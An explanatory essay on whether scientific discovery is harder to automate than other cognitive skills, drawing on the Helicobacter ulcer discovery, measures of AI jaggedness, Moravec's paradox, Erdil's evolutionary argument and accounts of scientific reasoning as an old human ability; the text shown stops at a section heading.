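# Is scientific discovery harder to automate than other cognitive skills?

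## What is compared, and what "harder to automate" means

Scientific discovery means finding out something about the world that nobody knew and giving other people good reason to believe it. Attempts to automate parts of this work go back to the 1960s, when a team at Stanford University built DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Adam, a robot of the 2000s, did more of this work. It compared competing hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to tell them apart, ran the experiments and revised its estimates. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026), who helped build Adam, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own.

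Machines now routinely take part in research, and they are also learning to translate, program, diagnose and negotiate. Will the abilities that make up discovery be automated earlier than other mental skills, later, or at about the same time? The answer depends on which part of discovery is meant and on what "harder to automate" means.

### The stages of research

Research divides roughly into five stages: choosing a problem, forming hypotheses, designing tests, carrying them out, and choosing between theories. The discovery that a bacterium causes most peptic ulcers (sores in the stomach or just below it) involved all five. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach acid and treated ulcers by reducing it. The rule was "No acid, no ulcer", according to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005). Medical schools taught that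 bacteria do not grow in the stomach.

Choosing a problem means deciding which question deserves time and money before anyone knows the answer. In June 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, was looking at a routine biopsy from an inflamed stomach when he noticed a thin blue line on its surface, which turned out to be bacteria. In his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter*, Warren (2005) recalls that his colleagues could not see them at first and then doubted that they mattered. He kept looking for two years and found them in about a third of the stomach biopsies he examined. Other people had described such bacteria many times over the previous century but had treated them as curiosities. Warren added research judgement, also called research taste, which is the ability to tell which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are in.

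Hypothesis generation means producing a candidate explanation that was not among the options given. Warren suspected from the look of the tissue that the bacteria had caused the inflammation rather than arriving after it. The bolder hypothesis, that they cause ulcers, came later. In the philosopher Paul Thagard's reconstruction, *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997), it took shape around the time that Barry Marshall, a young doctor who had joined Warren, saw the results of their first joint study. The stages therefore do not always follow a fixed order, since testing one hypothesis suggested the next.

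Designing a test means choosing observations that will come out differently depending on which hypothesis is true. Most of Warren's samples came from patients with visible ulcers, which damage the surrounding tissue and made the samples hard to interpret. He and Marshall therefore took biopsies from healthy-looking stomach lining in 100 consecutive patients. They wanted to know whether normal stomachs contain the organism, whether it would grow in a laboratory dish, whether it was associated with inflammation, and how it related to symptoms and disease.

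The project nearly failed during testing. The first 34 specimens produced no growth, according to *Managing dangerous liaisons* (Snow, Hatzios and Salama, 2026). Technicians were throwing the dishes away after 48 hours, as they did with ordinary samples. Over Easter 1982, a dish stayed in the incubator for five days according to Warren, or six according to Snow and colleagues, and colonies appeared.

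Theory choice, the last stage, means deciding which of several rival theories to accept or pursue on the available evidence. The study found the bacteria in all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers (just below the stomach) and in 80% of those with stomach ulcers. A defender of the acid theory could still reply that bacteria settle in tissue that is already damaged. The Australian gastroenterology society accepted 59 of the 67 papers submitted for its next meeting but rejected Marshall's. He then swallowed a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining), which showed that they could cause inflammation but not that they could cause ulcers. In 1986 the two men began a trial of whether antibacterial treatment kept ulcers from coming back. In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health concluded that infected ulcer patients need antimicrobial drugs in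 addition to acid-reducing ones, according to *Helicobacter pylori in peptic ulcer disease*. This was fifteen years after the blue line and twelve years after the 100-patient study.

Accounts of automated science often start after the problem has been chosen. King's description of an AI scientist begins with forming hypotheses, and the builders of the robot Adam had settled on yeast genetics before it ran its first experiment. Thagard objects that the standard computational model of discovery, which treats discovery as a search through a space of possibilities, takes the problem as given.

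Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, distinguish an "easy problem" from a "hard problem". In the easy problem, scientists specify an input, an output and a way of scoring the result, and a machine optimises. The best-known case is AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The hard problem is to come up with such a specification. They judged in 2024 that existing systems could not do this, and in 2026 King still listed picking out important questions, rather than merely tractable ones, among the things people do better. Estimates of how much of science has been automated will therefore be much higher if they leave out the choice of problems.

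### Routine research and new frameworks

A second division, between work within an accepted framework and work that replaces it, applies at every stage. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a framework of theory and method that they all accept. In his account, unsolved puzzles occasionally accumulate and a new framework, or paradigm, replaces the old one.

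Battleday and Gershman argue that routine research can't be equated with the execution stage, or revolutions with problem choice, because first-year graduate students doing normal science struggle most with what to work on. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people and AI agents work together in science, also treats the stage of research and the kind of research as separate dimensions. Within the single stage of reading the literature, collecting papers on a settled topic is a different job from weighing papers that contradict each other.

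*Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) gives three criteria for when a change is big enough to count as a new framework: it has a large effect on later research, combines earlier knowledge in a new way, and makes some of that knowledge obsolete. The ulcer discovery largely meets these criteria within its own field, although acid-reducing drugs remained part of the treatment. Relativity was a bigger change. According to *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), Einstein started in 1905 from dissatisfaction with the internal consistency of existing theory and ended up discarding deep intuitions about space and time.

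Discoveries on either scale are rare, which makes them hard to study. A test of AI systems can contain thousands of routine tasks but only a handful of revolutionary discoveries. The two kinds of research may also differ in difficulty for machines, so a person can expect, without contradiction, that routine work will be automated early and the creation of new frameworks late.

### How language models learn

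Most AI systems that now attempt research are built on language models. A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers that learns by predicting how a text continues. Developers give it an enormous amount of text, called the training data, and after each prediction they adjust the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. The model has to learn a good deal of chemistry to predict the text of a chemistry textbook well.

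Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more common. The checker may be a program that runs the model's code, a proof verifier, or a second model trained to imitate human ratings. Developers can also connect a model to tools such as a search engine or laboratory software and let it choose its next step, which makes it an agent.

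A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which nothing in its training data was written. Models generally do not keep learning in any robust way after release (Jedlička, 2026, *Quo Vadis?*), so the cutoff stays fixed until developers train the model again. An agent with a search engine can still read newer material. Without one, the model cannot have seen the solution to a problem that scientists solved after the cutoff, so the cutoff helps distinguish discovery from recall.

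### Three meanings of "harder"

"Research is harder to automate than translation" can mean that machines will match people at translation before they do at research. It can also mean that machines currently fall further short of people in research, or that bringing a machine up to the human level takes more data and compute (the amount of calculation) for research. People switch between these claims, but one can be true when another is false. All the figures in this table are invented.

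| Skill | Year machines match the best people | Gap to the best people today | Compute needed to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating contracts | 2034 | 5 points | 1 unit |
| Diagnosing engine faults | 2028 | 40 points | 10 units |
| Choosing research problems | 2031 | 20 points | 100 units |

Translating contracts is the hardest of the three by date of automation, although it has the smallest gap and needs the least compute. This may be because law firms keep their documents private and nobody pays for the remaining work. Diagnosing engine faults has the widest gap but is automated first, because manufacturers have decades of repair records and a strong incentive to use them. Choosing research problems is the hardest only by compute.

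The gap also depends on which people the model is measured against. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose two baselines, average adults or experts. They express the gap in standard deviations, subtracting the human average from the model's score and dividing by the typical spread of human scores. For research, even the expert average may be too low a standard. Warren's colleagues were trained professionals, yet at first they could not see the bacteria on his slide, so a machine that only matched them would have missed the discovery despite reaching the human level.

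Morris and colleagues use this measure to study jaggedness, an AI system's uneven pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks compared with people. (Moravec's paradox is the well-known claim that what people find hard tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa.) Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks, after each score is put on the human scale. The index is zero if the model beats people, or trails them, by the same margin on every task.

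The worked example uses only two older Google models and two tasks, so it does little more than illustrate the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, giving an index of about 1.5. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.47 above the average on the same puzzles, and the index fell to 0.91. The newer model had closed a gap of a full standard deviation in one generation, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting dates from present gaps.

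### When every stage has to succeed

Jaggedness matters a great deal for research because the stages depend on each other. Suppose that people supply the problem and a machine handles the remaining four stages, with a success rate of 0.95 at three of them and 0.30 at the fourth. If the project succeeds only when every stage does, its chance of success is the product:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30 ≈ 0.26

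If the machine became perfect at the three strong stages, its chance of finishing a project would rise only to 0.30. Raising the weak stage from 0.30 to 0.35 instead would have the same effect. The machine looks impressive if judged by the average of its four success rates, but poor if judged by how many projects it finishes.

The rates in this calculation must be conditional, meaning that each one measures how often a stage succeeds given that the earlier ones went well. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) sets up its tests this way. For experiment design, the system is given a finished research idea and only has to plan the experiments, so a bad idea of its own cannot spoil the plan.

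Automating one task can improve a whole field much less than it improves that task, as AlphaFold shows. It transformed the prediction of protein structure, but a new drug must also be non-toxic, dissolve properly and get through clinical trials. Jedlička reports an informal estimate by John Jumper, one of AlphaFold's creators, that AlphaFold has made structural biology as a whole about 5 to 10% more efficient.

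One way to soften the effect of multiplication is to give the weak stage to a person. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, uses the same product rule but assigns each task to whichever is better at it, human or machine. If a human scientist succeeds 70% of the time at each of the four stages, the human alone finishes 24% of projects, the machine alone 26%, and the two together 60%. Large gains can therefore come long before full automation. But handing work back and forth has drawbacks. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work economically as a sequence of steps and find that a firm may do best to leave a step with the AI even where people are better at it, if the steps on either side are also automated.

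Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. Ten independent attempts at 26% each give about a 95% chance of at least one success, and one is enough when the result is easy to check, as with a mathematical proof. A decisive check of the ulcer hypothesis, however, took years. The attempts must also fail for different reasons, because repetition adds little if they all overlook the same possibility. It isn't safe to assume that they do. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports an experiment in which twelve leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses when given open-ended questions in two natural sciences.

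King, by contrast, thinks each component of science can already be automated and the main remaining difficulty is integrating them. If he is right, a table of success rates for each stage would not measure that difficulty.

### The three answers

One answer to the title question is that research will be automated earlier than most other cognitive skills, and King leans this way when he calls science "particularly well suited" to AI. The opposite answer is that it will be automated later. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* supports this answer by arguing that the shortcomings of current agents are inherent in how developers train and deploy them. Coey's answer is that science is not a special case. It will be automated like the other skills that evolution favoured in people, and it might not be the last.

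## The evolutionary argument that research should be automated early

The best-known reason to expect machines to master research early comes from robotics. By 1965 computer programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. Researchers then attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. The reasoning programs had performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table (Moravec, 1991, *The Universal Robot*). The Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera, needed about five hours to cross a large room, stopping to compute for about 15 minutes before each metre (Moravec, 1984, *Robots That Rove*).

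### Moravec's observation and his explanation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, generalised from these experiences in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it is comparatively easy to bring computers to an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This original form of Moravec's paradox is narrower than the popular version, which covers tasks of every kind.

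Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for both. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Moravec thought it was "not all that intrinsically difficult", and that people find it hard because their brains do it badly. People rarely notice how good they are at seeing and walking, because nearly everyone can do both.

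In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) compared advancing computer performance to water slowly flooding a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks.

This map has no label for research, and Moravec did not expect machines to master it early. In 1991 he grouped common-sense knowledge and intuitive problem solving with perception as areas where ordinary computers were a million times less capable than people. He described machines "doing the research" only for the years after 2050, when robots would already see and move as well as people.

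### Which tasks count as evidence

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts the observation itself. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), an essay for the publication AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has ever tested it and that it rests on a biased sample of tasks. He sorts tasks by whether people and machines find them easy or hard:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
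|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, which are boring, or hard for both, which seem hopeless. They discuss tasks that are hard for only one of the two, such as soccer, which is hard for machines, and search, which is hard for people. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 of each of the four kinds. Half of the tasks that are hard for people are then easy for machines, so difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for machines. But among the 50 tasks that researchers discuss, every task that is hard for people is easy for machines, which makes Moravec's paradox look like a law.

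An earlier forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, makes the same point and concludes that the true correlation is probably close to zero. It lists geopolitical forecasting among the tasks that are hard for both people and AI, but such classifications can change. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

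This objection is strong against the popular version of the paradox but weaker against a claim about why particular skills are hard, which could be true even if the overall correlation were zero. It still removes much of the support for that claim, because people who offer the evolutionary explanation usually illustrate it with the cases that made the paradox famous. A fairer test is to write down predictions in advance and check them later.

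### Erdil's argument

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the research group Epoch AI, made such predictions in December 2024. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) he calls his picture speculative and accepts that human and machine difficulty correlate weakly at best. His argument has four steps:

1. The genome is too small to store the brain's connections, so evolution mainly shaped how the brain learns.
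2. Evolution refines an ability deeply only if the ability is old and strongly affects survival or reproduction.
3. The abstract reasoning used in research is recent, and being good at it probably brought little reproductive advantage.
4. People are therefore far from the best possible performance at it, and machines should catch up early if developers can find enough training data.

### The size of the genome

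The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each one stores a single byte, the brain holds 100 terabytes. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each can take four values, which need two bits to record, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Erdil's figure of "400 MB" is too low, but the correction doesn't weaken his argument, because the brain would still hold about 130,000 times as much information as the genome.

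Moravec used an early form of this comparison in 1998. An insect's genome has a few hundred million bits for about 100,000 neurons, or thousands of bits per neuron, which is enough to specify each neuron's connections. The human genome has less than a tenth of a bit for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons.

Most of what an adult brain contains must therefore come from learning, and Erdil estimates how much calculation this takes. He treats each firing of a synapse as roughly one arithmetic operation and assumes that a synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second:

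10^14 synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second = 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second

A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion (10^9) seconds, so the total is 10^23 to 10^25 operations. Moravec's 1998 estimate, scaled up from the retina, was 10^14 instructions per second, which is at the bottom of Erdil's range.

According to Erdil, leading AI systems already matched or exceeded these amounts in 2024, and they learned from far more data than a person ever sees. He infers that the brain must have better algorithms, at least for the tasks where people are still ahead. He uses the evolutionary part of the argument to try to identify those tasks.

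But evolution may also have improved the way the brain learns, which could help a person who takes up algebra as much as a child who learns to walk. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raises this possibility in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). He accepts that evolution probably gave people a large head start in vision and movement, but notes that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, although both are recent. This suggests to him that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

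If Sutskever is right, the evolutionary newness of research gives machines much less of an advantage. Erdil answers that the brain runs several algorithms and only some of them beat their artificial counterparts. For example, many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them, which no person can do. The disagreement is about which algorithms a scientist relies on, and the size of the genome can't settle that.

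### Old skills and rewarded skills

Natural selection is slow. Erdil notes that even a trait as valuable as antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to predominate in laboratory bacteria. Selection also refines an old skill only if being better at it helps an organism survive or reproduce. Basic communication is old, but a gifted communicator gains little when everyone else is bad at it. Erdil thinks that selection for communication was weak until human culture began to evolve quickly, and this helps explain why fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots.

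His yardstick allows for some recent evolution. At 25 years per generation, 100,000 years is 4,000 generations, which is long enough for several simple and valuable traits to spread one after another, but probably too short to evolve anything as elaborate as the visual system. The argument therefore depends largely on the claim that research brought little advantage.

People are also not necessarily very bad at a skill just because it is recent. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Newman, 2025) compares multiplication with chess. A cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. But IBM's Deep Blue computer needed 480 custom chips to narrowly beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

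Moravec estimated that Deep Blue had one thirtieth of the brain's computing power, and suggested that Kasparov might apply his brain to chess with about that efficiency. For general calculation, he rated people at less than one instruction per second, out of a capacity of 10^14. The chess figure is generous, since a laptop now plays better than Deep Blue did. But people are still enormously better adapted to chess than to arithmetic, even though both are new in evolutionary terms.

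Research could fall anywhere between the two. Newman sees no evidence that people are close to a limit in managing a research programme or finding the principle behind a set of data, and points out that evolution did not optimise them for either. This is a stronger reason to think machines will eventually do better than people than to think they will do so early.

### Whether research is really new

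*The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (Lee, 2024) explains why evolution might not have selected strongly for inventiveness. Once one person invents the spear, everyone else can copy it. A prehistoric genius might have gained nothing from being inventive if people had already invented every tool that was practical at the time.

Lee reaches the opposite conclusion about strategy and long-term judgement, which he thinks evolution strongly selected for. If he is right about both invention and strategy, Erdil's argument applies to some stages of research but not to research judgement. Devising an instrument is a kind of invention, but choosing a problem is closer to strategy, because a scientist commits years of work before knowing whether it will succeed.

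The researcher Seth Herd replied to Lee that people get much of their wisdom from stories of other people's successes and failures, which a machine can read too. Lee answered that such stories are a biased sample, since people pass on the surprising ones and leave out details that contradict their beliefs. Other writers reject the premise and argue that evolution selected for scientific reasoning itself.

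Narayanan disputes the premise for a different reason. Reasoning may be recent, he argues, but it builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, and there may be no separate skill of "abstract" reasoning that a machine could acquire without that foundation. Moravec had partly conceded this in 1988, when he wrote that reasoning works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it.

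Narayanan's evidence is the history of programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planning system that Moravec admired. These programs worked in narrow domains with fully specified rules, such as stacking blocks, but failed when people applied them to messier problems. Moravec himself described a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

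Some kinds of thought clearly don't need the foundation. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec compares calculation to ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, and writes that it is much easier to make the ripples in a shallow pan. An abacus, for example, calculates without the foundation. Probably not much of science can be done this way. Warren's discovery of the ulcer bacteria, for example, required both trained eyesight and a sense of what a normal stomach looks like.

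Language models weaken Narayanan's objection but don't remove it. They have learned much everyday knowledge from text without a body or an evolutionary history, so training data can apparently replace at least part of the foundation. In January 2026 he wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research was "still very much unsolved". AI systems have since proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but a proof has to satisfy fixed rules, which makes mathematics closer to chess than medicine is.

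### Wide gaps between people as a clue

Nobody can directly measure how much evolution has refined a skill, so Erdil proposes using the gap between the median person and the best, after equal training, as a proxy. Strong selection leaves people much alike, so a wide gap would mark a skill that evolution has barely refined and that should be automated early. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive in research as another for genetic reasons. The proxy also explains why the paradox is surprising, because people judge a task to be hard when the best performers are far ahead of everyone else.

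Chess and running fit the proxy reasonably well. A reader of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the fastest marathon, about two hours, with the nine hours an untrained 30-year-old would need to walk the distance, a ratio of 4.5. But a random person given 4.5 times as much thinking time would still lose to the best chess players. Machines also mastered chess before running, as the proxy predicts. By 1991 computers played chess at grandmaster level, while Moravec still planned to put the first general-purpose robots on wheels because legs used too much power.

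Another reader objected that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast, however much they trained. The first reader replied that gymnastics, unlike running, is not an ancient activity. That is true, but balancing and jumping are ancient, so the proxy's result depends on how broadly one describes the skill.

Mathematics also seems to fit, with wide gaps between people and rapid recent progress by machines. But the gaps are hard to interpret. Leading mathematicians have usually practised far more than the median person, so the comparison does not meet Erdil's condition of equal training. A large gap in output also need not reflect a large gap in ability. If a research project has five stages and one scientist is 50% more likely than another to succeed at each, the first will complete 1.5^5, or about 7.6, times as many projects. This difference in output could be mistaken for evidence that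 evolution had done little to improve the skill.

Erdil thinks that senior managers differ even more in ability than software engineers do, so by the proxy alone, management should be automated first. But he expected AI to make managers more productive without replacing them, partly for social and legal reasons and partly because there is so little data on management for AI to learn from.

### Erdil's forecasts and what has happened since

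Erdil listed four kinds of work that he expected machines to take over early, in whole or in part: the abstract reasoning parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill (such as novels and music), and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected machines to take longer to replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

The forecast for software looks accurate two years later. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into Rust in 11 days. Software work is not fully automated, however. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Automation has also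 come early to mathematics, as he predicted.

His forecast for science covered only abstract reasoning, which is just part of a scientist's work. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett (2025) judged that 6 of a medical scientist's 14 tasks need abstract reasoning alone, and that only one of those 6 is among the five most important. The other eight call for laboratory work, coordination with other people or long projects. They therefore expect machines to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before they can replace researchers entirely. These labels are guesses, and they place planning and directing studies among the tasks that need more than reasoning. That choice matters a great deal here because planning and directing studies includes much of what research judgement is for.

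In April 2025 Erdil told Patel that complex reasoning had always been likely to be automated early, because so many AI milestones since 1950 had involved it. He thought agency was a much harder problem, and expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045. His co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, who was somewhat more optimistic, listed coherence over very long tasks among the abilities AI still lacked.

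That ability has improved quickly. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 50% of the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (METR, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Most research projects are still much longer than this, and most of METR's tasks involve software.

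Erdil's successes do not show that evolution explains the order in which skills are automated. Programming is recent and did nothing for our ancestors' survival, but it also has an enormous supply of examples, and a computer can run the result. One could have predicted its early automation from the data alone, without Moravec's argument. Separating the two explanations requires old skills with plenty of data, or new skills with little.

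Object recognition is an evolutionarily old skill with plenty of data, and machines improved at it dramatically around 2012 and 2013. Narayanan points out that most of the scientific ideas behind this breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book. The missing step was running them on graphics chips. Driving depends heavily on perception and quick physical control, yet by January 2026 driverless cars were carrying passengers on public roads and were, in Narayanan's words, "already much safer than human drivers". Both cases count against simply ranking how hard skills are to automate by their evolutionary age. They are compatible with Erdil's full theory, in which enough data can make up for worse algorithms, but data may matter more than evolution in that theory.

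Senior management and choosing research problems are both new skills with little data. Erdil calls the shortage of good data "the only roadblock" to automating abstract research, and he expected developers to get around it by paying people to produce examples and by generating more with AI. That is plausible for exercises with known solutions but less so for choosing problems, because even an expert paid to write an example may not know for years whether the choice was good.

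## The evolutionary argument that scientific reasoning is an old human ability

Erdil's case for early automation assumes that the reasoning used in research is recent and brought our ancestors little advantage. But several philosophers and psychologists think people needed this kind of reasoning to hunt, to learn as children or to understand each other, long before anyone did science.

The evolutionary argument is an attempt to explain why people can learn calculus when their Stone Age ancestors never needed it. Alfred Russel Wallace, the naturalist who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, raised a version of this puzzle in 1870. He argued that selection could have given prehistoric people a brain only slightly better than an ape's, yet he thought their brains were almost as good as a philosopher's.

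### Tracking as hypothesis testing

In *Tracking Science*, Liebenberg (2013) argues that hunters already needed scientific reasoning to track animals. He had studied physics and mathematics at university before learning tracking from hunters in the Kalahari, and he distinguishes two methods. In systematic tracking, the hunter follows one sign after another and relies on generalisations from experience, such as that only porcupines leave prints of a certain shape. This is too slow on hard or stony ground. In speculative tracking, the hunter works out what the animal was probably doing, predicts where it went and looks for signs there, and needs a new hypothesis if there are none.

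Liebenberg's most striking example comes from his own tracking near Cape Town, where he found the tracks of a caracal, a wild cat, that had pounced to the left, twisted around and jumped back to the right. He first supposed that it was chasing a mouse, since a bird would have flown away after the first pounce. But a mouse should have left claw marks in the sand, and there were none. The prints of the second jump were also deep, even though the jump was short. The next morning he realised that the cat had probably leapt straight up to catch a bird in the air. He had not known that caracals could do this, so he had come up with a hypothesis that was not among his original options.

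But Liebenberg had also taken a course in the philosophy of science, so this example doesn't show that traditional hunters reason in the same way. In *The roots of scientific reasoning*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers offers better evidence from Liebenberg's earlier work with the !Xõ people of the Kalahari. The poison on their arrows takes 6 to 48 hours to work, so a group of two to four hunters may have to follow a wounded animal for days. They propose explanations for faint signs, argue about them, and look for further signs that would support or undermine each one. They have also learned a great deal about nocturnal animals from tracks, and scientists have only recently confirmed some of what they learned.

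In a test reported in *Tracking and the interpretation of spoor* (1997), a team of Ju/'Hoan San trackers correctly reconstructed what animals had done in 98% of 569 cases. But this accuracy doesn't show which method they used, since a team might score this well through systematic tracking alone.

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2015) accepts that speculative tracking would have helped people survive, but calls the step from there to modern science "very debatable". Liebenberg's answer to Wallace depends on that step. In a later presentation, *The CyberTracker Story* (2026), Liebenberg writes that one needs to show that tracking involves the same reasoning as physics and mathematics.

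Carruthers claims only that tracking and science use the same kind of inference, in which people accept the hypothesis that best explains the evidence, judged by standards such as accuracy, simplicity and fit with their other beliefs. He denies that tracking is itself a science, because hunters want to eat a particular animal, not to understand nature in general. He found no direct evidence that trackers care about simplicity, although he would "bet a very great deal" that they do. He also concedes that mathematics may be an exception, since people trained in it might reason in a fundamentally different way.

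Carruthers thinks these standards are largely innate. Adults teach very little tracking, and boys practise by themselves on the trails of insects, lizards and birds around the camp. The boys also hear detailed stories about hunts, but he argues that they could not make sense of the hunters' decisions unless they already had the standards.

Scientific reasoning could be innate and help hunters without having evolved for hunting, and Carruthers leaves its origin open. Most hunter-gatherers share meat equally, so a good tracker's children eat no better than anyone else's. But successful hunters father more children, so selection could have worked through mate choice.

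Even by Liebenberg's dates, this kind of reasoning is not very old. He traces systematic tracking back about two million years, but his earliest direct evidence of speculative tracking is a bow and arrow from 71,000 years ago. Animals watch their own trail for predators, so he thinks an archer could get close only by predicting where they had gone. Shells and red ochre, which people collected for their looks, suggest that the necessary creativity existed about 110,000 years ago. Moravec put the age of abstract thought at less than 100,000 years. The two therefore roughly agree about how old this reasoning is, and disagree mainly about how much it helped our ancestors.

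Carruthers thinks scientific reasoning draws on an intuitive grasp of physics, animals and minds, and on an imagination that may go back 400,000 years, to the first carefully symmetrical stone tools. Language perhaps joined these abilities about 100,000 years ago. If he is right, evolution had much longer to refine the separate abilities than to refine scientific reasoning as a whole.

### Children as theory builders

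The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik traces scientific reasoning to childhood instead. *The baby in the lab-coat* (Faucher, Mallon and colleagues, 2002) sets out her view to criticise it. She holds that infants are born with theories about the world and revise them when the evidence goes against them. She thinks scientists use the same mental process, and in her words they "are big children". In her view, evolution produced this process because young children have so much to learn, and science is a by-product.

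This version avoids the problem with dates, because children had to learn about the world long before anyone made a bow. It also has experimental support. Robert McCauley, a philosopher who doubts Gopnik's conclusion, summarises the findings in *Scientific Method as Cultural Innovation* (2013). Six-month-old infants notice statistical patterns and can infer from a population what a sample of it will look like. Three- and four-year-olds infer causes from probabilistic evidence, even when it conflicts with cues from spatial proximity. Toddlers who see something unexpected look for evidence through play.

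These experiments show that young children learn well from evidence, but not that they build theories as scientists do. Carruthers points out that scientists depend on written records and on colleagues who find their mistakes, while a small child has neither. By age four or five, nearly all children explain what people do by their beliefs and desires. Yet in the mid-twentieth century many professional psychologists were behaviourists, who rejected such explanations, and it took a lot of argument and data before the field accepted them. If children reached their view by theorising, some of them should get stuck at behaviourism, but apparently none do. Carruthers concludes that this understanding of minds matures by itself, much as language does.

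### Peirce's guessing instinct

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued that people guess the truth too often for it to be chance. In *Guessing*, an essay from around 1907, he estimated that a being with no leaning towards the truth could come up with a million million explanations for any phenomenon. Even with only a million to choose from, it would make about half a million wrong guesses on average before finding the right one. But by Peirce's count, Kepler tried only 18 wrong hypotheses before finding the orbit of Mars, and Galileo made one wrong guess about how falling bodies accelerate. Peirce thought this was because the human mind developed under the laws of nature and therefore "naturally thinks somewhat after nature's pattern".

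Peirce's count leaves out everyone who guessed wrong before Kepler and Galileo. Scientists also usually start with some relevant knowledge, and Kepler knew a great deal of astronomy. Peirce himself notes that earlier knowledge can help people form a hypothesis, which is then partly a deduction and only partly a guess.

Peirce supports his claim with a story and an experiment. After someone stole his watch on a steamer, he talked to about twenty waiters and noticed nothing suspicious, but then suddenly felt sure that one man was the thief. A detective had sensible reasons to follow someone else, but Peirce was right. The story is weak evidence because people rarely write about their failed hunches.

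The experiment, which he ran with the psychologist Joseph Jastrow, is more convincing. A machine pressed on a person's finger, changed the pressure by less than 1% and then changed it back. The person had to say whether the middle pressure was greater or smaller, and how confident they were. Peirce recalled about a thousand answers in which the person had felt no difference and was guessing, and about 600 of them were correct. Chance would give about 500, with a standard deviation of 16, so the result is more than six standard deviations above chance, which is too high to be luck.

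The effect was therefore probably real, but it isn't hypothesis generation, because there were only two possible answers and the finger had received the information needed to choose between them. Unconscious perception of this kind may help a pathologist notice an odd blue line on a slide, but it does not explain how anyone thinks of a new theory.

In a passage reprinted online as *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, Peirce also connects the instinct mainly to two subjects: how mechanical forces act, and how people and some animals think and feel. Much of modern science deals with other subjects.

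### Science as unnatural

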